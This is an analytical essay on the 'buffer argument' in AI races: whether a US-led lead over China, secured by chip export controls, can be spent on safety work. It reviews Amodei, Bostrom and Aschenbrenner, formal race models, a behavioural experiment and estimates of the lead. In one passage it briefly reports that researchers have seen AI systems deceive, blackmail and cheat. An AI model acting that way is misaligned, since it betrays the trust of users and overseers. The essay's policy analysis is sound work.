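# Spending a lead on safety: the buffer argument in AI races

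## The argument and what it assumes

In the debate over how fast to build advanced artificial intelligence, the buffer argument holds that a country or coalition that is ahead can use part of its lead to build powerful systems more carefully and still build them first. The lead is usually measured as the number of months the other side needs to match the leader's best system. The buffer is the part of the lead that the leader can give up without losing first place.

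The best-known statement of the argument is Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which proposes that democracies deny autocracies the chips and chip-making equipment they need to build powerful AI. This would slow the autocracies "for a few years". The democracies could then "spend" that buffer on building their own systems with more attention to the risks, while still moving fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". A common legal framework of industry standards and regulation would govern the race between companies inside the democracies. Amodei describes the whole plan as a path to a "slight moderation" in AI development.

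Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a commercial stake in the plan. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a law covering every Western developer would bind the firms that might otherwise profit from Anthropic's caution. His claims about what the plan would achieve therefore need checking against assessments from people who do not sell AI.

About a year earlier, he had put numbers on the idea in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's podcast and newsletter. If the United States is two years ahead of China, he said, maybe it can spend six months of that lead making sure that what it builds is safe. He offered this as an illustration and called it a guess that might prove futile.

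In the example, if the leader stops for six months and the rival carries on as before, the lead falls from 24 months to 18. Working at half speed for a year also shortens the lead by six months. In general, a leader that runs at a fraction *s* of full speed for *T* months loses (1 − *s*) × *T* months of lead, provided that both sides otherwise advance at the same pace and the rival does not speed up by copying. Much of the dispute over the argument concerns those conditions, and the rest concerns whether six months of care would improve safety.

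### The dilemma

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Moving it forward takes compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and some work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment research is unfinished. Amodei calls the training of AI systems "more an art than a science" and lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours that researchers have already seen in them. Finding and fixing such faults takes months and compute that could have gone into the next, stronger system, so a competitor who skips this work builds that system sooner.

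Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China are even in AI, it makes rational sense for both to keep pushing, because the technology has so much economic and military value. He agrees with American opponents of AI legislation that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down. But he also thinks that AI systems need careful handling and that an even race leaves no room for it, because the United States would have to worry both that China's systems are unsafe and that China will use them to dominate the United States.

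Amodei's way out is to stay ahead by holding the rival back rather than by accelerating, which would use up the time that care requires. Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, lengthen the lead without requiring the leader to hurry. They target compute because a government has a better chance of stopping chip shipments than the spread of ideas, and because, in Amodei's view, the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and raw computation.

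Timing matters because of takeoff, the period in which AI systems speed up AI research, from automating programming to surpassing human experts. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that this loop had already started at Anthropic, and that it might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself. He fears it will end in a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at ten to a hundred times human speed. AI advances much further in a month during takeoff than it does today, so a month's lead means a larger gap in capability, and a month's delay gives up more progress.

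### Earlier versions

The reasoning predates the contest over chips. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) described a "race dynamic", which exists whenever one project fears that another will overtake it, even if there is no actual competitor. He notes that the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany was close to building one.

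In Bostrom's simple model, each team chooses how much to invest in safety, and investing more slows it down. When all the teams are equally capable, the team with the fewest precautions wins, so every team is driven towards taking none. When capability varies a lot, the pressure eases, because taking slightly fewer precautions is unlikely to change the order in which teams finish. Bostrom writes that it is desirable for a leader to know it is ahead, because it then has "some margin for additional safety precautions". But he did not build a strategy on that margin, and preferred collaboration between projects.

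Bostrom came closer to Amodei's version three years later, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He asks the reader to suppose that a method for controlling an AI needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished. In a tight race, a team that stops to do this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. He also imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a frontrunner with enough of a lead could use it and stay ahead. Bostrom was writing about whether developers should publish their code and ideas, and one of his concerns was that openness narrows the gaps between them and so removes the option of pausing.

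Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the frontrunner had to be an American-led alliance of democracies facing China, whereas Bostrom's could be anyone. In his 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, he argues that a healthy lead provides the "margin of error" for the dangerous period around superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. The alliance could "cash in" parts of its lead, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of the takeoff, or by moving a large fraction of its compute from making systems more capable to making them trustworthy. He thinks a two-year lead would provide the time needed, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

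Aschenbrenner's position contains a tension that Amodei's version inherits. Aschenbrenner also believes that a lead of only months could be militarily decisive if takeoff is fast. The more valuable each month is, the stronger the reason to get ahead, but also the more a leader sacrifices by using a month for safety work.

### Six premises

Laid out in steps, the argument needs all of the following.

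1. A lead exists and can be measured.
2. The leader can keep it.
3. The leader will spend part of it on safety.
4. The months available are enough to lower the risk materially.
5. Companies at home will not race it away.
6. The rival's response will not cancel the gain.

A government that wants only to win needs the lead to exist, to last and to survive the rival's response. If it also wants safety, it depends on the argument's claims about using the lead for safety work, how much the extra months would help, and companies at home.

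The argument assumes, first, that the leader can measure its lead. A leader that thinks it is two years ahead but is only eight months ahead will come close to losing first place if it spends six months on safety. A leader that underestimates its lead will hurry unnecessarily. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a modelling paper, cites earlier work in which a developer that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability and so raises the risk. Accurate knowledge can also do harm if the rival has it. In Bostrom's model, a team that learns it is behind cuts its own precautions to catch up, and the overall risk is highest when every team knows every other team's capability. But *Information Hazards in AI Races* also cites a model in which a developer that learns it is far behind gives up, which lowers the risk.

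If the leader cannot protect its lead, rivals can use the months it spends on safety to catch up. Aschenbrenner, who worried most about theft, argued in 2024 that poor security at American labs would let China steal the key algorithms or even the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who then took fewer precautions could get through takeoff faster than the victim. Rivals can also catch up by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The usable lead is therefore what remains of the measured lead after subtracting everything that theft, copying, measurement error or a sudden advance by the rival could wipe out. In the argument's favour, the lead only has to last through the critical period. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over ten to fifteen years, but he placed the critical period in 2026, 2027 or, at the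 latest, 2030.

The argument also assumes that the leader will spend some of its lead on safety, which a lead allows but does not require. If the leader spends none of it this way, export controls only let it race from further ahead, and its own systems are as dangerous as before. Amodei sees the trillions of dollars a year to be made as the obstacle, and by his account in January 2026 American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and light regulation. Still, a leader has some selfish reason to be careful. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, points out that precautions also benefit the leader, because a winner whose AI destroys the world has won nothing. A self-interested leader would therefore take some precautions, though probably fewer than everyone else would like.

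It is harder to judge whether those months would be enough. Bostrom separates state risks, which grow with the time spent in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come from a particular transition and depend on how well people have prepared for it. If building superintelligence is a step risk, delay helps only if people use the time to prepare well. Bostrom thought that if the control problem turned out to be very difficult, significant progress on it might continue for a century or more, and six months is a small fraction of that. But he also imagined a frontrunner with a six-month lead in digitally emulating human brains. Its emulated researchers, running 100,000 times faster than people, could do fifty thousand years of thinking about the problem before the frontrunner faced competition. Whether a lead is long enough therefore depends a good deal on how much of the safety work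 AI systems can do, and on whether anyone can trust what they produce.

Some critics think no plausible lead would be enough. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that calls for stopping, gives AI researchers almost no chance of success with what they now know. On that view, it makes no difference who builds superintelligence or how careful they intend to be. If this is correct, the buffer argument fails, no matter how long the lead is or how well the leader guards it.

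America's lead is also held by several competing companies. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models. A two-year lead over China doesn't protect a company from a close American competitor. In Bostrom's model, more competitors mean more risk, because each has a smaller chance of coming first and is more willing to take risks. Amodei's remedy is a law that binds every competing developer, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, so that each can take precautions knowing the others must do the same. Without such a law, the companies can race each other at full speed and use none of the lead over China for safety.

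The last assumption concerns how the rival will react. It can spend more on its own chips, steal more, cut back its own safety work or attack. Bostrom warned that in a winner-takes-all contest a lagging project might launch a desperate strike, and that the frontrunner, foreseeing this, might strike first. Aschenbrenner also fears last-ditch sabotage, but he expects that once an American victory looks certain, China will have no option but to negotiate. The United States would then offer non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits in return for safety norms and nonproliferation. The same imbalance of power could lead to an attack or a deal, and the buffer argument depends on which.

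Even a peaceful rival eventually finishes its own system. By Amodei's arithmetic, it does so eighteen months after the leader, and its engineers may have taken no extra care. Bostrom thought a frontrunner might use such an interval to achieve enough global coordination to stop the launch of unsafe systems. Aschenbrenner proposes a nonproliferation deal. Amodei ends his passage on the buffer with the democracies ahead and their companies under common rules, but leaves open what they should do about the rival's system.

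### Neighbouring positions

Someone who wants to race as fast as possible can support the same export controls as someone who wants a safety buffer. The racer would keep all the months gained, while under the buffer argument the leader should accept a smaller lead in return for time or compute devoted to safety. Until the leader actually delays something, an outsider may struggle to tell the two positions apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but reads the end of Amodei's essay as a commitment to racing that rules out trying to do very much. He also doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing leads anywhere good. Amodei's phrase "slight moderation" does little to answer him. Giving up six months of a twenty-four-month lead would be a more serious concession, and by September 2026 Amodei was publicly calling for pacing, which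 means deliberately advancing AI more slowly than possible without necessarily halting.

A pause that all sides agreed to and kept would remove the danger of being overtaken. Amodei calls stopping "fundamentally untenable" because if every company in the democracies stopped, the autocracies would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. Aschenbrenner finds the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that secretly broke the treaty could gain a huge edge within months. Much of the buffer argument's appeal is that the plan doesn't need the rival's consent, but it also leaves the rival's own work to continue under no safety conditions at all. Bostrom argues for collaboration instead, since projects that work together have less reason to hurry or fight and can share what they learn about control. Amodei has not ruled out an agreement. He told ChinaTalk that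 a truly convincing demonstration that AI endangered civilization might change the calculation on both sides, and he advised people who want a pause to make producing that evidence their first task.

A company gains the least from slowing down when it does so alone. Others will build the same thing nearly as fast, as Amodei says, so the frontier still advances and the extra care covers only that company's own systems. He does see some value in setting an example. He told ChinaTalk that a visibly responsible company gives regulators a reason to go after irresponsible ones, and that the threat of legislation can improve behaviour even when no law exists. The threat works only while companies believe that a legislature might act.

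## When a leader has reason to spend its lead

A leader will spend part of its lead on safety only if it expects to gain more from the caution than it loses by letting its rival come closer. Researchers have used simple mathematical models to work out how far ahead the leader must be, how much its rival must fear losing and what each side must know about the other for this to happen. The models give different results on whether a longer lead makes the leader more careful, largely because some reward a wide margin of victory and others reward only victory.

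### The follower's temptation

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the simple model that Bostrom later described in *Superintelligence*. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. (From here on, *s* stands for safety rather than speed.) Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

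A winner whose AI works gets a payoff of 1. The losers then get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the amount by which a rival's win reduces a team's payoff. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Before anyone knows whether the AI will work, the winner's expected payoff is *s* and each loser's is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

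Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the follower is behind by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. So it undercuts the leader when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

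The leader's own payoff is *s*, so it chooses the highest level of safety that won't provoke the follower into overtaking it. That level is *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

In this model, making a system completely safe means giving up one unit of capability, so Δ expresses the lead as a share of that unit. If complete safety took 30 months, for example, a six-month lead would be Δ = 0.2. With that lead and *e* = 1, the follower would take almost any risk to avoid losing, so the leader can reach a safety level of only 0.2 before its lead is used up. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent.

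At *e* = 0.5 the leader can set its safety at 0.4. The follower could still win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because losing is also worth 0.2 to it (half of 0.4). At *e* = 0.2 the leader can choose complete safety. To win, the follower would have to accept a 20 per cent chance of disaster, which would make winning worth 0.8, the same value it places on the leader's certain success.

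### A longer lead or a less feared defeat

Safety equals Δ/*e*, the lead divided by the enmity, so doubling the lead has the same effect on the leader's caution as halving the enmity. The buffer argument focuses on the lead, but the leader's caution also depends on how much its rival dreads losing, because the enmity that matters in the derivation is the follower's.

A single policy can change both the lead and the enmity. Suppose that export controls double America's lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also convince China that defeat would mean subjugation, which raises its enmity from 0.5 to 1. America can maintain a safety level of 0.4 both before and after the controls. The deal that Aschenbrenner wants to offer China would lower its enmity, if China believed the offer. In this model the offer would do more good before an American victory looks certain, while China is still deciding how many precautions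 to drop.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used the same model to work out a commercial method, the windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to give a share of any enormous AI profits to good causes. Because the winner keeps less of the profit, a company gives up less by losing the race.

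Suppose *e* = 1, Δ = 0.2, and every company pledges half the prize to good causes. If the companies value those causes as highly as their own profits, enmity effectively falls to 0.5 and the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If they regard the donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, safety rises only to 0.32. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with that much money might be able to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. A government that had just gained a decisive military advantage would be even harder to hold to its promise.

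The leader in the model has a strong reason to spend its lead, but this is partly a result of the model's assumptions. A narrow win is worth as much as an easy one, so the leader has no use for a margin and turns all of it into safety. Real companies earn more when they are further ahead, and governments want a margin in case they have misjudged their rival. Each team in the model also chooses only once, so the leader never has to decide what to do as the follower closes in.

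### What the teams know

The Δ/*e* rule applies only when both teams know the size of the gap. Armstrong and colleagues compare that situation with one in which each team knows only its own capability, and with one in which no team knows even that. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. For *e* = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

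| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Throughout the model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When every capability is public, the leader cuts safety in any close race, and close races are common. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take large risks, and they seldom win. Private knowledge can still be more dangerous than public knowledge. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when every capability is public.

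More teams usually mean more risk, but extra teams can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

All these figures are averages over every line-up of teams that chance might produce, so they don't imply that a leader with a large lead should hide it. When capabilities are public, a large Δ allows the leader to be careful, whereas a team that doesn't know its position chooses the same safety level whether it is far ahead or far behind. The buffer argument therefore needs capabilities to be public, which is helpful in lopsided races but dangerous in close ones.

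States may not meet that condition. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could assess the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

### Slowing down while the race goes on

A real leader can slow down, watch what its rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models this. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1.

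There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a hazard, meaning a rate at which disaster strikes if it hasn't already. The hazard stays level or grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

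Suppose the two firms are level and exactly on the threshold. Each can race, or it can pace, which means advancing at speed *g* so that it never rises above the threshold. Racing adds 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than pacing. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both pace. If a firm's rival will race regardless, pacing lowers the firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way.

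Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with what they call the effective hazard, a single constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as unattractive as the actual, changing hazard does. They look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and find three regions:

- **Effective hazard below (1 − *g*)(α − β).** The firms race, and permanent pacing cannot hold. Each firm does better by racing to the end than by pacing together.
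- **Effective hazard between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down, because the result depends on how the other responds.
- **Effective hazard above (1 − *g*)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

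For instance, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. A higher hazard and more patient firms also favour pacing.

The firms in this model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. A hazard that is "low" by this standard could still be far higher than the public would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

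#### When one firm is ahead

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to let it catch up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the values above and an effective hazard of 0.9, for which both equilibria exist. The leader starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the follower has 0.1. The leader slows to half speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, and both pace from then on.

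By the model's formulas, this slowdown is worth 0.370 to the leader for each unit of its starting profits, compared with 0.345 if it races. But if the follower will keep racing after it draws level, the slowdown is worth only 0.340, so the leader races. The lead and the hazard are the same in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on how it expects the follower to behave after catching up.

Amodei's leader spends some months of its lead and still arrives first, but the leader in this model gives up its whole lead, and in return its rival stops racing. A government that considers second place intolerable would find that hard to accept, even though the leader ends up level with its rival rather than behind.

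A larger lead makes the exchange less attractive, because the leader would lose ground for longer before its rival began to show restraint. With the same numbers, slowing down at once beats permanent racing only if the lead is smaller than about 0.29. For a leader on the threshold to gain by slowing down whatever the size of its lead, the effective hazard must be above (1 − *g*)α.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite result because their leader gains only room for precautions from its lead. In the newer model, the leader profits from every bit of its lead until the follower takes it away. If export controls lengthen America's lead, the effect on its caution therefore depends on what American companies and officials want the lead for. A longer lead gives them more to spend on safety if they see it as insurance, but more to lose by spending it if they see it as a source of income or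 military power.

A leader may also decide against pausing because safety has fallen too far behind. In this model, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until the safety threshold catches up with them, which Bostrom would call a state risk. A leader far above the threshold would face a long, dangerous wait and give up growth in the meantime, so it prefers to race on. A leader closer to the threshold will wait, sometimes after a short further sprint. The incentive to be careful is therefore weakest when safety is furthest behind, which favours slowing down early.

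The model understates the case for the buffer argument because it assumes that the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. In the model, a leader that slows down only waits for safety to improve, but in the buffer argument it puts the time and compute it saves into safety research. If that raised *g*, slowing down would be worth more. The size of the gain would depend on how much extra staff and compute can speed up the research.

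Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The logic of the three regions probably carries over, since a disaster would hurt both countries. But nobody knows what α, β or the hazard would be for a government, so the numbers don't carry over.

### Seeing the other side slow down

In the region where racing and pacing are both possible, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race if the other does. The threat deters a firm only if its rival can tell when it starts to race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, *L*, between when a firm builds a system internally and when its rival sees it in use. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

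If the hazard never rises as high as (1 − *g*)α, pacing remains possible only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting an embedded evaluator, an outside inspector with employee-like access, report on their internal progress. They give METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, as an example. Their model with a delay treats a hidden system as harmless until its developer deploys it, so it leaves out accidents inside the laboratory.

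*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months earlier, studies two firms that can stop but cannot start again. In the model, danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both firms have stopped. The paper begins with a public exchange from January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but repeated his doubts about enforcing it.

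When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither advances past a ceiling. At the ceiling, the proportional gain in profit from advancing further no longer exceeds the hazard, even if the rival stands still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

The ceiling can still be very high. In one of the paper's examples, each firm receives a share of a prize that grows with its own technology. If the shares are equal no matter who is ahead, both firms stop after 1.0 unit of development, when there is about a 22 per cent chance that disaster has already happened. If the shares depend on relative position (with a sensitivity of 1 in the paper's formula), the ceiling rises to 3.5 units and the chance to about 78 per cent. Both firms have perfect information and act rationally. As with enmity, the danger is greater when a firm loses more by coming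 second.

The race becomes more dangerous when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster happens, and it is certain to happen. A firm that stopped alone would fall behind while its rival carried on, and would still face the danger its rival was creating. If the news arrives quickly enough, both firms eventually stop, but they go past the ceiling because each would rather stop second.

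The analysis also covers a firm that suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while two rational firms almost always stop when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, both outcomes are possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each is tempted to wait instead of stopping first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

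These results make the buffer argument less appealing as a plan that doesn't need the rival's consent. Unless the hazard is very high, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model gains from slowing down only if the rival later holds back too. The rival is more likely to do so if it can see the slowdown and believes it is genuine. An American company that quietly spent three months on safety would lower its own risk during those months but give nobody else a reason to follow.

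### How people play a race game

The players in these models calculate their interests exactly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how real people behave. Of 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished. The main analysis uses 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Each participant played a technology company racing against another. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

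Unsafe moves also exposed a player to a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, analysed a race with the same payoffs for each round. When Unsafe play is one and a half times as fast and the final prize is large, everyone is better off with Unsafe play if the risk is below about 33 per cent. Above about 78 per cent, players learn to be safe without any help. In between, they drift towards Unsafe play, although all would do better if everyone were safe. Each of these three ranges contains one of the experiment's three maximum risks.

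The participants' behaviour varied much less than that analysis would suggest. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but the participants did not. A separate test of each participant's appetite for risk also did not predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

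The evidence on leaders and followers comes from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. They estimate the effect of position with a regression that controls for both players' previous moves, but don't report separate overall rates of Unsafe choices for players who were ahead and players who were behind. After a round in which both had played Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice.

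The effect of position reverses after a player's own Unsafe move. The coefficients then imply that each extra step of lead raises the odds of another Unsafe choice by roughly a fifth. Simpler regressions that ignore this reversal show that players who are ahead are, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The paper's title therefore claims more than its results support. Part of the pattern is mechanical, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, and winners had on average played Unsafe more often than losers.

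The opponent's last move mattered more consistently. In those simpler regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent had chosen it. This fits the idea that when one side takes risks, the other becomes more likely to take them too. But in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, the effects of the opponent's move and of position both fall just short of significance (*p* = 0.057 and 0.064). A new experiment designed to test both effects would have to confirm them.

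Even if confirmed, the result would be only weak evidence about companies and states. A setback in the game hurts only the winner, whereas the disasters in the models hurt everyone, including a follower that played safe. The players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, which is far more than the US government knows about the Chinese government. They were anonymous individuals with a few pounds at stake and no shareholders, voters or generals to answer to. Because every participant had a competitor, the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

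The game is more useful for testing whether being ahead by itself makes people careful. Among players who had just played Safe, there was some evidence that it does. But players who had just taken a risk were, if anything, more likely to take another the further ahead they were, and an AI company that took the lead by hurrying would have more in common with them.

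## Measuring the lead

A leader has to know how long its lead is before it can spend part of it. Estimates of America's lead over China range from nothing to about two years, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Some researchers test AI models and work out how long the follower took to match the leader's scores. Others compare compute, which is a better guide to how fast each side can advance than to where each stands now.

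### Dating the match

Most researchers who estimate when trailing models matched leading ones compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. This roughly amounts to comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. For each day in the period, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

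Epoch used a lenient standard for a match. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

The length of a lead also depends on the date from which it is counted. In April 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). The lead is eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, but only five if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the top score above Kimi K2.6's. Epoch uses the second method, but the first measures how long a rival takes to match a new system.

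In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag of about eight months between the American frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)). It estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the test results, then compares the best American and Chinese models over time.

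Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lead in hacking skills only. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. Open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. It also said it could not predict from this result whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

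Later estimates are at the upper end of that range or above it. An October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the general gap could reach nine months as Chinese companies lost access to rented chips and found American models harder to copy. That figure is a projection from press reports and is less well supported than the test results.

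### What the tests miss

Developers can tune their models to well-known tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, whereas CAISI found a lag of eight months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics competitions, scoring 96 or 97 per cent. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus scored 60.

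The same pattern appears across 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark. For each test, the team set score thresholds and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The results were nearly the same when the team counted only Chinese open models.

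The team suspects that the gap on real work is larger still, but some errors may make the measured gap too large. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may set them up badly. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have made the leading closed models look further ahead.

Percentage gaps can be especially misleading. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence compared a DeepSeek model's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench test with an Anthropic model's 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Scores tend to bunch near the top of a test, and a 3 per cent difference does not correspond to any particular number of months. In November, the best Chinese model scored 47 points on a different index and the best American one scored 65, a gap of 28 per cent,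 according to Tom's Hardware.

A model's lag also varies by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, released in June, comparable overall to an American model from six months earlier, but in cyber skills to one from four months earlier. Even within cyber, AISI found a lag of four months on short, specific tasks and almost seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on that attack than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so AISI's headline range may understate its lag. AI research may be the skill that matters most for the buffer argument, but none of these tests measures it directly.

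Outsiders also cannot test unreleased models. Epoch notes that leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so its four-month figure may understate their lead. Chinese companies can hold models back too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, claims that they increasingly keep their best models proprietary. If so, open-weight models will become a poorer guide to what China can do.

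Even a perfect test would show only how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. A leader planning to slow down needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. The WeirdML team calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several tests 4.3 months later, in January 2025, but nobody could have measured that gap when o1-preview came out.

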